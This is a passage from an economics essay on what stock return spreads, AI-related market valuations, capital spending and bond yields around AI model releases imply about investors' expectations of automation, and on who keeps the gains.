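Matthew Barnett replied to this objection by comparing semiconductor shares with the rest of the market, arguing that only relative prices matter. This avoids part of the discount-rate problem, because a change in interest rates does not change the ratio between the two prices if both groups' profits are spread over time in the same way.

The ratio then measures chipmakers' share of all future profits. Suppose chipmakers rise from 5% of the stock market's value to 10%. Investors have doubled their forecast of the fraction of profits that chipmakers will earn, but they may expect an economy that needs a lot of chips to grow by either 2% or 20% a year. Barnett can plausibly argue that chipmakers would earn an unusually large fraction of profits in a transformed economy, but that is a separate claim that relative prices cannot confirm.

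The reply also fails when profits arrive at different times. Suppose investors learn that growth will rise from 2% to 5% ten years from now. One company will earn all its profits before then, and another will earn all its profits in year 20. Neither has any special connection with AI. The second company's profits keep pace with the economy, so they are about 35% higher than investors had expected.

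The first company's share price doesn't change, because neither its profits nor interest rates over the next ten years have changed. The second company's price depends on ψ. If ψ is 0.5, interest rates after year 10 are 6 points higher, which outweighs the extra profits, and its shares fall by 26%. If ψ is 1.5, those rates are only 2 points higher, and its shares rise by 11%. The second company's return is therefore either 26 points below the first's or 11 points above it, even though AI has given neither company an advantage over the other.

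Chipmakers can earn large profits while customers are still building data centres, so they may resemble the first company more than a young biotechnology company does. If ψ is 0.5, they would outperform the biotechnology company on news of faster growth even if they sold no more chips. AI-exposed employers may be more like the biotechnology company, because analysts forecast faster long-term growth for them. In that case, a rise in interest rates would reduce the measured spread.

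Researchers can partly correct for this by comparing companies with similar growth forecasts, or by using bond yields to see how far interest rates moved during the event. If exposed companies' profits arrive five years later on average and long-term rates rise by 0.2 percentage points, the correction is roughly 5 × 0.2, or 1 percentage point. That is a fifth of the ChatGPT spread, too little to overturn the result. If rates rose by 2 points over several years, the correction would be about 10 points and would depend heavily on guesses about when each company will earn its profits.

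### Estimating the common effect

Economists have found ways to recover a missing intercept in other settings, and it isn't always large. Wolf, in *The Missing Intercept*, sets out conditions under which an increase in private spending affects the whole economy in the same way as an increase in government spending. When those conditions hold, researchers can estimate the economy-wide effect from past changes in government spending. For the American tax rebates of 2008, this method suggests an intercept close to zero, so a simple comparison between households would have given nearly the right total. Full automation has never happened, so researchers have no past episode from which to make a similar estimate for AI.

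The method of Matthes and colleagues might be easier to adapt, because it compares units to identify when shocks occurred. In their example, a national increase in military spending raises government spending more in Virginia than in Wisconsin, by a known amount. If the two states' economies diverge in the expected proportion, that suggests a national shock, and the researchers can then look at what happened to the country as a whole.

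For AI, researchers would use exposure scores to build a long-short portfolio and use its daily return to estimate how much AI news arrived each day. They would then measure how the whole market tends to move on days with a lot of AI news. If the market rose by 2% for every 1% that AI news added to the spread, a 5% spread would go with a 10% rise in the market, and researchers would have an estimate of the common effect.

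Daily prices for thousands of companies are an advantage here. When Matthes and colleagues applied their method to yearly data on American states, they learned little about the total effect of government spending. With quarterly data on counties, they found that stock market wealth has large effects on national employment and pay. A bigger difficulty in studying AI is that other news also moves exposed shares relative to the rest. A fall in interest rates may lift both technology shares and the market, and researchers using the method would wrongly attribute the market's rise to AI unless they removed that effect first.

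The method also works only if companies differ in their exposure to AI, and it becomes less precise as they grow more alike. If the gap between exposed and other companies halves, the same amount of AI news moves the portfolio half as much, while unrelated news moves it as much as before. News that AI will soon do every kind of work might affect all companies similarly and barely move the portfolio, so it would look like a day with little AI news.

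## The case that market-wide prices already reflect large AI effects

A long-short portfolio cancels any effect that AI has on all companies alike, so economists must use economy-wide figures to measure that effect. Two of these figures, technology companies' spending on AI and the market value that AI-related companies have added since 2022, suggest that somebody expects very large gains. US government bond yields are harder to reconcile with this view because they have tended to fall when AI companies release new models.

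### What five companies' spending implies

Wachter and Wachter begin with the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, most of which now goes on data centres and the chips inside them. The five companies spent $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. For 2026, company forecasts and an analysts' estimate for Microsoft add up to about $755 billion. That is 2.4% of American GDP, compared with about 1.5% at the peak of the telecommunications boom in the late 1990s.

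The next step is to assume that this spending will pay for itself. A company should keep buying equipment until the last dollar's worth only just covers its cost. In the model, investors in the AI sector require a 15% return and the equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, so the last dollar of equipment must produce 40 cents of output a year. As a formula,

α × (z/K)^(1−α) = r + δ

where z is the sector's productivity, K is its stock of equipment, α is a constant of one-third, r is the required return and δ is the rate at which equipment wears out. If z rises and the right-hand side stays the same, K must rise by the same factor. The growth of the equipment stock therefore reveals how much more productive managers think AI has become.

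Before the boom, Wachter and Wachter assume, the companies bought only enough to replace what wore out. Spending of $155 billion at a 25% rate of wear implies equipment worth $620 billion. Suppose productivity then jumps by a factor of m. In the first year the companies must expand their equipment to 620 × m and replace what has worn out, and in the next three years they must maintain the larger stock:

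spending over four years = 620 × (m − 1 + 0.25) + 3 × 0.25 × 620 × m

Actual and expected spending from 2024 to 2027 comes to $2,452 billion, which makes m about 2.7. If the jump were smaller, the investment would lose money.

Of that total, $1,090 billion is an estimate for 2027, a year for which no company has published formal guidance. Stopping the calculation in 2026 would reduce the jump to about 2.0. But more recent forecasts don't suggest the 2027 figure is too high. Goldman Sachs reports that analysts expect the large technology companies to spend about $800 billion in 2026, although not all of it on AI. According to EconoTimes' *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027* (2026), the bank expects AI investment worldwide to rise from $1.1 trillion in 2026 to $1.8 trillion in 2027.

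### From the AI sector to the whole economy

The AI sector produced about 3% of output before the boom, so multiplying its output by 2.7 adds about 5% to GDP, or roughly $1.7 trillion a year at the current size of the American economy. Schubert roughly estimated that the AI models of 2023 could save $1 trillion a year in wages, so managers could justify the spending so far without expecting most work to be automated.

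The larger figures need further jumps. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another 2.7-fold jump in each of two years, 2029 and 2030:

| Further jumps | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI sector's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5 percentage points | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20 percentage points | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58 percentage points | 39% |

Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% probability because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty about a yes-or-no event, and they point to how widely forecasts of advanced AI differ. They did not derive it from investment or share prices. The average of the three outcomes is about 26 percentage points, and the spending data support only the first 5.

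Even the third outcome is smaller than what some AI developers have described. Amodei has written of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Wachter and Wachter interpret this as 300 million additional workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or $52 trillion a year in total. That is about 22 times what the AI sector would produce after the first jump, and reaching it would take roughly three more jumps.

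### The part that comes from share prices

For the years after 2030, Wachter and Wachter infer the probability of a productivity jump from the stock market. In May 2026 the S&P 500's dividend yield was 1.06%. Inflation-protected government bonds yielded 2.7%, and adding an assumed 5% risk premium gives a discount rate of about 8%. Under the Gordon formula, the dividend yield equals the discount rate minus the growth rate, so investors must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year after inflation. In the model, dividends grow only when productivity jumps, and each jump adds 169%. The yearly probability of a jump must then be 7/169, or about 4%.

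This figure of about 7% is Wachter and Wachter's headline forecast for long-term growth. The investment data determine only how that growth is divided between the size and frequency of the jumps. If each jump were half as large, jumps would have to be twice as likely, and long-term growth would still be 7%.

The 4% probability therefore depends on the 7% growth rate, which looks too high as a measure of AI's effect. Dividends would presumably have grown without AI. If ordinary growth accounts for 2 of the 7 points, the probability falls to 3%. The dividend yield also leaves out the cash that companies return to shareholders through buybacks. Buybacks worth 1.5% of market value a year would lower the probability further, to about 2%. The calculation also applies the expected growth of the whole index to the AI sector, although most companies in the index are outside that sector.

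### Whether the spending is a reliable signal

Capital spending reflects the beliefs of a few companies' managers, who could all be wrong. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than their customers needed. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the same could happen with AI, which would make the construction boom the largest misallocation of capital in history.

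The companies might also be racing for a market that only one can win, in which case their total spending would exceed what any single consistent forecast justifies. Wachter and Wachter repeated the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the sole survivor, and the implied jump ranges from 2.0 at Amazon to 6.1 at Oracle. This doesn't answer the objection, because if one of five equal companies expected to take over the whole market, it would need five times as much equipment even if AI had not become more productive.

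The gains could also be real even if companies overbuild. American railway companies expanded their network from about 9,000 miles in 1850 to 254,000 in 1916, and their successors eventually abandoned 63% of the track. But GDP per person nearly tripled between 1850 and 1910.

### Twenty-seven trillion dollars of market value

Share prices imply more optimism about AI than AI investment does. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2025 that generative AI would bring American companies extra profits worth about $8 trillion today, with a plausible range of $5 trillion to $19 trillion. Its economists first used this estimate to argue that AI investment was not too large, as Fortune (2025) reported in October. A month later, two Goldman analysts, Dominic Wilson and Vickie Chang, compared the estimate with share prices. *Goldman says the stock market has already priced in the AI boom* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports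 their finding that AI-related companies had gained over $19 trillion in value since November 2022, the top of the plausible range and more than twice the central estimate.

The gap has widened since. Goldman Sachs's June 2026 update put the gain at about $27 trillion and the central estimate at $9 trillion. Some of the $27 trillion is unrelated to AI, since Amazon would have grown anyway. *高盛再谈AI热潮现状* (赵) reports a narrower count from the same research, about $14 trillion for companies whose business is more purely AI.

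We can translate these totals into economic growth using Goldman's view that AI may eventually raise American GDP by about 15%. If that 15% rise corresponds to the $9 trillion, and profits rise in proportion to GDP, a gain of $14 trillion requires GDP to rise by 23% and a gain of $27 trillion requires 45%. The spending planned up to 2027 requires only about 5%.

Investors don't have to expect as much growth if they expect AI companies to receive more of it. 赵 describes an optimistic case in which American companies earn half of the world's AI revenue, capital takes an unusually large share of income, businesses adopt AI faster and investors discount profits less. Several of these conditions would have to hold at once to account for the added value. Some buyers may be paying for insurance against AI as well as for its expected profits. The $27 trillion counts only the winners' gains, so it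 overstates the market-wide effect if part of those gains came from companies that AI has hurt.

Wilson and Chang suggest two mistakes that could have inflated prices. Investors may value a chip designer, a model developer and a cloud company as though each will keep the same dollar of a customer's spending. They may also treat temporary profits as permanent, although competition usually erodes the profits from an innovation.

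Goldman Sachs points out that prices have not risen relative to forecast profits in 2026, because the forecasts have risen too. This offers limited reassurance, because much of what chipmakers earn comes from the five companies' spending. High investment and high profits are therefore partly the same evidence. If the spending peaks, suppliers' profits may fall even if AI works well. Goldman expects AI investment to make its largest gain relative to GDP in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes, and growth in American corporate earnings to slow from 36% in 2026 to 11% in 2027.

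### Why transformative AI should raise bond yields

The prospects of faster growth and of extinction can pull share prices in opposite directions, but both raise real yields, the interest on bonds after inflation. Like people who expect to be much richer, people who doubt that they will be alive to spend their savings have less reason to save. Adding a yearly probability of catastrophe, q, to the interest-rate rule in the previous section gives

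r = δ + q + g/ψ

where δ is again impatience, not the rate of wear. A 1% yearly chance of extinction therefore raises the real yield by 1 percentage point, as much as an extra point of growth does if ψ is 1.

By this rule, bond investors don't seem to expect anything transformative. With Chow and colleagues' values of 1% for δ and 1 for ψ, the real yield of 2.7% in May 2026 implies average growth of 1.7% a year for thirty years, if we ignore the risk of catastrophe. Wachter and Wachter inferred growth of 7% from the same yield combined with share prices.

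Uncertainty could explain part of the difference, because people save more when they are unsure how well off they will be. In Wachter and Wachter's model, growth comes in rare jumps. A 4% chance of a jump each year adds about 3.7 points to expected growth once the AI sector makes up the whole economy, but with moderate risk aversion it raises the risk-free interest rate by only half a point. In most years no jump happens, and people still want savings for those years. If the AI sector stays at 8% of output, the rate rises by less than 0.2 points. Low real yields are therefore good evidence against steady rapid growth but poor evidence against a small chance of a very large jump.

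### Yields fall when new models come out

Andrews and Farboodi test the theory using changes in yields rather than their level. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If investors take transformative AI seriously and the simple theory is right, real yields should rise when a release brings good news about AI's progress.

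Average yields on US government bonds fell by more than 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks after the release. Yields on inflation-protected bonds followed a similar pattern. Most of the decline began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access.

Many other events moved bond prices in those weeks, so Andrews and Farboodi tested whether chance could explain the pattern. They drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases. The fall in ten-year yields within 15 trading days either side of a release was larger than almost any that the random dates produced. After a correction for testing many maturities, the p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect) was 0.04. With a window of 30 days either side, it was 0.13.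 A second test, which shifts the bond data in time and makes fewer assumptions about release dates, gave p-values of 0.08 for the shorter window and 0.15 for the longer one. This is reasonable evidence of an effect, but it depends on the window.

The pattern is clearer around good news. Yields fell around the 17 releases for which the Metaculus forecast date for general AI moved earlier, with corrected p-values of 0.007 and 0.04. They did not change significantly around the other 13. Yields still fall around good news when Andrews and Farboodi drop any two or three releases, although dropping some combinations makes the declines statistically insignificant.

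Share prices hardly reacted, with the S&P 500 and Nvidia mostly moving as they did around random dates. This is close to the test proposed earlier for the common effect, but it isn't sensitive enough to rule out a large effect. If the market's volatility is 20% a year, its return over 60 trading days has a standard deviation of about 10%. Averaging 30 separate windows would reduce the error to nearly 2%, but these windows overlap, so the real error is larger. An average gain of 1% per release could therefore go unnoticed, even though 30 such gains would raise the market by about 35%.

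### Four explanations for falling yields

Taken literally, the interest-rate rule implies that investors lowered their forecasts of consumption growth after good news about AI. With ψ at 0.5, a fall of 0.098 percentage points in the yield implies a cut half as large, which matches Andrews and Farboodi's estimate of 0.049 points per release. Under their model, the fall in the yield could instead mean that investors lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or an end to scarcity, by about 0.098 points per release.

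On the first reading, the 30 releases together lower expected annual growth by 1.47 percentage points, enough to cut growth from 2.5% a year to about 1%. Andrews and Farboodi themselves call such estimates surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible, and they discuss several alternatives in which investors could expect faster growth and still accept lower yields.

One, which they attribute to Caleb Maresca, concerns who receives the gains. Suppose AI raises shareholders' income by $300 billion and lowers everyone else's by $100 billion. Total income rises by $200 billion. But if the people without shares hold most of the safe bonds and expect to be poorer, they will want to save more, and yields will fall.

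Ricardo Caballero's version doesn't require anyone to become poorer. Wealthy households save a larger fraction of any gain than other households. If they receive $200 billion and save 80% of it, they have $160 billion to spend on assets, compared with $20 billion if the same amount had gone to households that save 10%. The additional saving lowers interest rates, which can support high share prices and more investment in AI.

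In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron offer a third alternative, in which growth makes government debt safer. Tax revenue rises slightly faster than GDP, while spending on pensions and health care depends mainly on the number of old people. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would raise the value of the government's debt by $1.3 trillion and could lower yields by about 70 basis points. An extra 0.5 points would leave the debt at 124% of GDP in 2055 instead of 172%.

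On that scale, only about 0.013 points of extra growth per release would explain the 9-basis-point fall they report around 17 earlier releases. The fall in yields could therefore mean that investors had become slightly more optimistic about growth or, under the simple rule, considerably more pessimistic.

Andrews and Farboodi find that contracts insuring against a US government default did not become systematically cheaper around the releases, which is some evidence against the public-finance explanation. This evidence is limited because Kung, Lustig and Paron expect most of the fall in yields to come from lower inflation and a smaller reward for holding long-term bonds, not from a lower risk of default. But inflation can't be the whole explanation, since yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too. The public-finance explanation also depends on Congress keeping the extra revenue, but Congress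 cut taxes within a few years of the surpluses of the late 1990s.

### Open and closed models

Nearly all the releases that Andrews and Farboodi study are closed models, whose weights are private. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) adds open-weight models from companies such as Meta, Alibaba and Mistral, for a total of 23 open and 24 closed releases. Long-term yields fell by roughly 10 basis points around the closed releases and rose by roughly 10 around the open ones. Across all 47 releases, the change was close to zero.

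If this holds up, the puzzle of a 1.47-point fall in expected growth largely disappears, because the declines no longer accumulate. It also suggests that investors are responding to something as well as technical progress, perhaps to who will profit from it, since open and closed models use similar technology. A better closed model concentrates gains in a few companies, which would lower yields in Maresca's and Caballero's models, while a better open model spreads the gains more widely and may lead many businesses to borrow and invest.

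Björkegren's evidence for this explanation is weak. In some tests, the rise around open releases is hard to distinguish from the general trend in yields, and Björkegren warns that release dates could coincide with other news. The paper also finds no meaningful difference between releases that moved the AGI forecast earlier and those that moved it later, a difference that is central to Andrews and Farboodi's argument. Andrews and Farboodi report similar results when they add Meta and DeepSeek, which released open models.

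### Borrowing to build

Yields fell around many releases, but their general level rose. In May 2026, thirty-year government yields reached their highest level since 2007. According to Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026), analysts blamed AI borrowing for part of the increase, along with inflation and changing expectations of the Federal Reserve. Technology companies had raised $250 billion in debt by early June. De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls (2026), in *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates*, explain that this borrowing could raise government yields because it adds to the supply of long-term debt, and investors require higher yields to hold it all.

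Higher yields from this source would be an effect of AI, but they would be weak evidence about whether households expect to be rich, because companies also borrow to build data centres that turn out not to be needed.

The effect also seems modest so far. PIMCO (2026) estimates that ten-year yields rose by about 51 basis points between late February and late May. It attributes 38 of them to changing expectations about interest rates and only 13 to the extra reward for holding long-term bonds, which is the part that additional supply should affect most. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) adds that AI companies' bonds push up government yields most when investors treat them as close substitutes for government bonds. Many of those bonds have started to pay a larger premium over government debt, which suggests that investors see the two as less similar than before.

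### Reading the three prices together

Return spreads, market-wide stock prices and real yields are each consistent with several beliefs about automation, but together they narrow the possibilities. Employers' shares hardly move if AI does little, or if it does a lot and customers receive all the savings. Only real yields would distinguish these two cases. If yields rose while the market fell, that would suggest investors fear a catastrophe, which a spread cannot detect.

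The table gives the expected reaction to news that strengthens each belief. Since 2022, the spread among employers has been small and positive, the value of AI companies has risen very sharply, and yields have fallen around releases of closed models. This evidence comes closest to the rows in which AI suppliers or wealthy shareholders receive much of the gain. The match is loose because the three kinds of evidence cover different periods and the bond results depend on which models are included.

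| What investors come to expect | Return spreads | Whole stock market | Real yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does little more than it does now | Near zero | Little change | Little change |
| AI does much office work, and employers keep part of the savings | Exposed companies outperform | Modest rise | Small rise |
| AI does much office work, and customers receive the savings | Near zero | Little change | Rise, as most people expect to be richer |
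| AI does almost all work, and most households share the gains | Small between exposed and other companies; labour-heavy companies outperform if shareholders keep enough | Rise if ψ is above 1, fall if it is below 1 | Large rise if growth is steady, much smaller if it depends on rare jumps |
| AI does almost all work, and the gains go mainly to wealthy shareholders | As in the row above | Probably a rise | Little change or a fall |
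| AI does much of the work, and its suppliers keep most of the gains | Chipmakers and AI developers outperform; little difference between employers | Rise if the suppliers are listed | Depends on who owns the suppliers |
| Faster growth greatly improves public finances | Depends on who keeps the gains | Depends on who keeps the gains | Government yields may fall even if other safe rates rise |
| Human extinction becomes more likely | Near zero if profits have similar timing | Fall | Rise |

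## Whether shareholders, workers or customers keep the gains

AI can do the same amount of work at two companies but raise the share price of one and ruin the other. The conversion formula represents this difference with a single number, the retained share θ. Much of the disagreement about what return spreads mean is about how large θ is.

### One saving, four outcomes

The insurer in the earlier example pays $300 million a year in wages and earns $100 million in profit. Suppose it also has revenue of $500 million and other costs of $100 million. In each case below, AI cuts the cost of its exposed work by $27 million a year, or 9% of its wage bill.

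If only this insurer can automate, its rivals' costs still determine what customers pay, so it can keep its prices the same, and its profit rises from $100 million to $127 million.

If every insurer automates, each can charge less, and any that doesn't will lose customers. In a fully competitive market, prices fall until the whole $27 million has gone to policyholders and the insurer's profit is $100 million, the same as before it automated.

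Workers may bargain for a share of the saving. For example, the remaining claims handlers may be the only people who can check the AI's decisions, and they might threaten to leave unless they are paid more. If they win half of it, profit rises to $113.5 million.

Finally, an AI supplier without close competitors can charge almost as much as its software is worth to the buyer. The insurer would still buy the software at $24 million a year, but its profit would rise only to $103 million.

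| Who can claim the saving ($ million a year) | Revenue | Wages | AI fees | Profit before | Profit after | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only this insurer can automate | 500 | 273 | 0 | 100 | 127 | 100% |
| All rivals automate and prices fall | 473 | 273 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| Workers win half of the saving | 500 | 286.5 | 0 | 100 | 113.5 | 50% |
| The AI supplier charges for the value | 500 | 273 | 24 | 100 | 103 | 11% |

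If investors expect the change to be immediate, certain and permanent, the return spread between the insurer and a company that AI doesn't affect is anywhere from 0 to 27 percentage points, even though AI does the same work in each case.

The spread can also be negative, even if both companies gain. The restaurant chain in the earlier example also earns $100 million, and it saves $15 million. If it faces little local competition and keeps half of that saving, its profit rises by 7.5%. If the insurer keeps only a tenth of its larger saving, its profit rises by 2.7%. The insurer's profit growth is then almost 5 percentage points lower, even though it is the more exposed company.

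New entrants can do more damage, because they threaten profits that the insurer was already earning. Before AI, a newcomer had to hire and train hundreds of claims handlers, and that expense helped keep prices high. Suppose a start-up can now handle claims with a few dozen people, and the insurer has to cut its prices by a total of $45 million to keep its customers. It still saves $27 million on wages, but its profit falls by $18 million to $82 million, so the shareholders' share of the wage saving is −67%.

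The insurer can gain at most $27 million from cheaper work, but it could lose its entire $100 million market value. If investors saw an 80% chance that it would keep the entire saving and a 20% chance that competitors would put it out of business, its shares should rise by only 1.6%. The return spread could therefore be tiny even if investors firmly believed that AI would do a lot of the insurer's work.

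Bloomberg's *AI's Threat to Entire Firms Is Driving the New Scare Trade* (2026) points out that the computer revolution of the 1990s raised American productivity but also made many travel agents, stockbrokers and video rental shops redundant. Cutting costs would not have saved Blockbuster Video.

### Profits and hiring at exposed companies

Eisfeldt and colleagues acknowledge that their interpretation of the ChatGPT spread requires shareholders to keep some of the gain. It therefore assumes that workers can't take all of it and that competition can't remove it. In support, they cite research finding that American employers have some power to hold down wages and that competition between companies has been low and declining.

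They also looked for evidence of who gained, starting with the difference between core and supplemental tasks. A task is core if the O*NET database rates both its relevance and its importance to the occupation highly enough. Correcting errors is a core task for a proofreader, so a publisher whose AI can do it needs fewer proofreaders. Preparing maintenance manuals is a supplemental task for an architect. If AI does it, the architect can spend the time saved helping clients obtain bids and award construction contracts. In the average exposed occupation, 77% of the exposure comes from core tasks.

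After ChatGPT's release, employers advertised fewer jobs in exposed occupations. An occupation whose exposure was one standard deviation higher had an 8% larger fall in advertisements and a 0.6% larger fall in hourly pay. Where all the exposure came from core tasks, these effects were roughly 13% and 1.2%. The pattern also held between occupations at the same company, so shrinking industries don't fully explain it.

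Shareholders seem to have done better. For each additional standard deviation of exposure, stock analysts raised their forecasts of a company's 2023 earnings per share by 2.6%, but their revenue forecasts didn't change significantly. This looks more like companies keeping their prices than passing their savings on to customers, although lower prices could also leave revenue unchanged if they brought in enough customers.

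Actual profits rose too. One standard deviation of exposure was associated with an increase of 0.13 percentage points in gross profitability (revenue minus the cost of goods sold, divided by total assets). The effect was more than twice as large when the exposure came entirely from core tasks. But gross profit can miss both savings on administration and the AI supplier's bill, because many companies record head-office pay and software subscriptions as overheads, outside the cost of goods sold.

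Eisfeldt and colleagues conclude that owners benefited more than workers. Pay fell, so there is no sign that workers received a large share of the savings. The evidence is also very early. The job advertisements run to August 2023, the wages to October 2023 and the profits to September 2024, when many competitors had barely begun to automate. For a few years, an insurer that automates before its competitors may look as though it will keep all the savings.

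From analysts' forecasts, Eisfeldt and colleagues calculate that one standard deviation of AI exposure should have raised a company's value by 6.7%, but share prices rose by only 1.7%. Their calculation has the faster growth fading gradually until 2037. Investors may have paid less because they expected competitors to catch up sooner. Some of the gap may also come from news that reached the analysts later.

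Hiring at exposed companies doesn't necessarily fall overall. Schubert told the Atlanta Fed conference in May 2026 that such companies hire less for the most exposed roles but may create new ones, and that most research so far finds small effects on employment. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) finds a similar mixture for the AI of 2010 to 2023: employers later wanted less labour for exposed tasks, but a shift of work to other tasks offset some of the loss. When a company redeploys people, its wage bill doesn't shrink, so its shareholders gain only if customers will buy the extra output at close to the old price.

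### The sell-off of early 2026

IBM belongs to the highly exposed group whose shares did well after ChatGPT's release, but its shares fell 13% on 23 February 2026. The Kent Clark Center, quoting The Economist, attributed the fall to vague worries about what AI meant for the company. By then, software shares were a third below their peak of the previous year.

Investors feared that AI would become capable enough to hurt software companies. Anthropic had released tools that made complicated legal, sales and marketing work easier, and with programming agents such as Claude Code, companies might soon write their own software instead of buying it. Software companies would then face new competitors, like the start-up in the insurance example, except that these would be their own customers.

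A widely read post by Citrini Research described a longer scenario, which Citrini said was not a forecast. In it, companies lay off office workers, their profit margins widen and their shares rise. Later, the people who lost well-paid jobs spend less, and the damage spreads to companies that had gained. Anil Kashyap, an economist on the Kent Clark Center's finance panel, objected that large organisations can't change nearly as fast as the scenario requires.

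Weighted by confidence, 61% of that panel were uncertain whether an AI boom in services would substantially reduce white-collar employers' valuations, while 10% agreed and 29% disagreed. Respondents were asked to assume the boom, so most were unsure what would happen to these shares even given large productivity gains. Those who disagreed weren't necessarily predicting a rise, since someone who expected a small fall would also disagree.

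Software shares then recovered most of their losses. The S&P 500 software and services index lost more than 26% between late January and its April low, according to *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (Jose, 2026). By 6 October it was up 5% for the year and at its highest since November 2025. Analysts had raised their forecast of the sector's 2026 earnings growth from 13.8% at the end of March to 20.6%.

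Some software companies did not share in the recovery. هيربرت (2026) reports in *أسهم شركات البرمجيات تنجو من تراجع الذكاء الاصطناعي*, a Financial Times article in Arabic translation, that the S&P 500's software shares as a group were slightly down for the year by 26 November. Fear of AI-assisted hacking had helped lift the security companies CrowdStrike by 72% and Palo Alto Networks by 89%. Microsoft had recovered, but Salesforce and Adobe were still down more than 30%, and Intuit, which sells tax and accounting software, had lost 58%.

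IBM's shares fell again on 14 July, by 25%. Together with the fall in February, that would reduce $100 of shares to about $65. But Deutscher's *IBM shares plummet 25% on weak preliminary earnings* (2026) reports a more ordinary cause for the July fall. IBM's revenue and earnings fell short of analysts' forecasts, and its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, attributed this to customers putting servers, storage and memory ahead of its mainframes. A high exposure score is little help in interpreting that fall, because it measures what IBM's employees do, not what its customers will buy.

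The investors quoted by Herbert thought the stronger software companies had large customer bases and proprietary data that would protect them from competitors. After ChatGPT's release, exposed companies with more data also gained more. Both episodes support the idea that investors expect such companies to keep a larger share of the savings, though fund managers usually offer their explanations after prices have moved.

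Changes in the expected retained share and in expected sales explain the reversal and the later recovery more easily than changes in how much work investors expected AI to do. Investors presumably expected more automation in February 2026 than in December 2022, yet the stocks of some of the most exposed companies fell instead of rising. Many had recovered by October, although AI had not become less capable in the meantime.

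Chipmakers' shares reversed as well. *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days* (Constantin, 2026) described investors moving from chips to software in early July. The chip index they were leaving was still up 87.5% for the year by 6 October, about 82 points more than software. By late November, the S&P 500's chip shares were also slightly down for the year. The two chip indexes differ, so the comparison is inexact, but a very large spread had disappeared in seven weeks. One reason was that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections made investors worry about limits on data centres. Kristina Hooper, a strategist at Man Group, said that investors don't know who the eventual winners and losers will be.

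### Profit margins and AI bills

If employers were already keeping large savings, their profit margins should be rising. *Top economist says AI just hasn't delivered on the productivity hype* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports figures from Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo. Profit margins at the "Magnificent Seven", the largest American technology companies, rose from around 15% to 25% between the first quarters of 2023 and 2026, but stayed at around 10% at the other 493 companies in the S&P 500.

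Slok's explanation is that most companies are slow to adopt AI because they have to deal with regulation, protect their data and reorganise their work. The same figures would fit an economy in which employers save a lot but pass the savings on to customers or pay them to the technology companies.

Flat margins are weaker evidence than they seem, because even quite large savings would barely change them. Suppose the 493 companies spend 20% of their revenue on wages and AI removes 12% of labour costs, saving 2.4% of revenue. If shareholders keep a quarter of that, the average margin rises from 10% to 10.6%, which is still around 10%. Flat margins do make it unlikely that most employers have already saved much more than this and kept it all.

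The technology companies' wider margins are consistent with suppliers taking much of the gain so far. But some of those companies sell chips and computing power to one another and spread the cost of data centres over several years, so current profits don't yet reflect the full cost of the building boom.

AI fees can use up what a company saves on labor. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, studied an attempt by Ricoh, a digital services company, to automate insurance claims processing. Ricoh paid about $500,000 to consultants and $200,000 a month in AI fees, and the work ended up costing three times as much as doing it by hand. Staff fell only from 44 to 39. To cover the AI fees alone, Ricoh would have had to save $480,000 a year on each of the five lost jobs.

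Yet Ricoh eventually tripled the division's productivity. If each of the 39 people now does the work of three, together they can do what used to take 117, and the fees come to about $31,000 a year for each of the 78 extra people Ricoh would otherwise need. That could be a bargain, but only if Ricoh has enough claims to process. The share of the gains it keeps depends on demand as well as on the supplier's price.

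### How little innovators have kept in the past

Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated how much of the value of new technology went to shareholders. Schumpeterian profits are those that innovation produces above a normal return on the money invested. If companies keep a large share of the gains from innovation, their profit margins should widen when productivity grows quickly. Nordhaus tested this with data on American nonfarm businesses from 1948 to 2001.

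Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept only 2.2% of an innovation's value over its whole life, with a range of 1.3% to 3.3%. They captured about 7% at first, and he assumed that this share then shrank by 20% a year as patents expired and competitors copied the idea. If the same shares had applied to the insurer's $27 million saving, its shareholders would have gained $1.9 million in the first year and about $700,000 five years later.

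These percentages are the closest thing to a historical estimate of θ, but the right value for AI could be lower or higher. Nordhaus's data include the profits of companies that make new technology as well as companies that use it, so the users alone may have kept less than 2%. But productivity also grows because of knowledge that anyone can use for free, so a company with its own data or an unusual lead over its rivals could keep far more than the average.

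The 20% rate of decline is an assumption based mainly on how long patent owners renew their patents. When Nordhaus tried to estimate it from profits, the results made no sense, apparently because profits and productivity both rise and fall with the business cycle. The final estimate doesn't depend much on the rate, because assuming a faster decline also raises the estimate of how much innovators kept at the start, and the two changes largely cancel out.

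The estimate is also old. Research that Eisfeldt and colleagues cite suggests that competition in America has weakened, which would raise the retained share, but even a tenfold increase would bring it only to 22%.

Nordhaus applied the estimate to the technology shares of the late 1990s. In his example, the "new economy" makes up 5% of a $10 trillion economy, and its productivity starts growing by 15% a year. If its entrepreneurs could keep most of the resulting gains for a long time, their companies would gain $5.8 trillion in value, close to the actual rise in share prices between 1995 and 2000. If they could keep only 7% of the gains at first, the increase would be $410 billion, so investors who were right about the technology could still have paid fourteen times too much for its profits.

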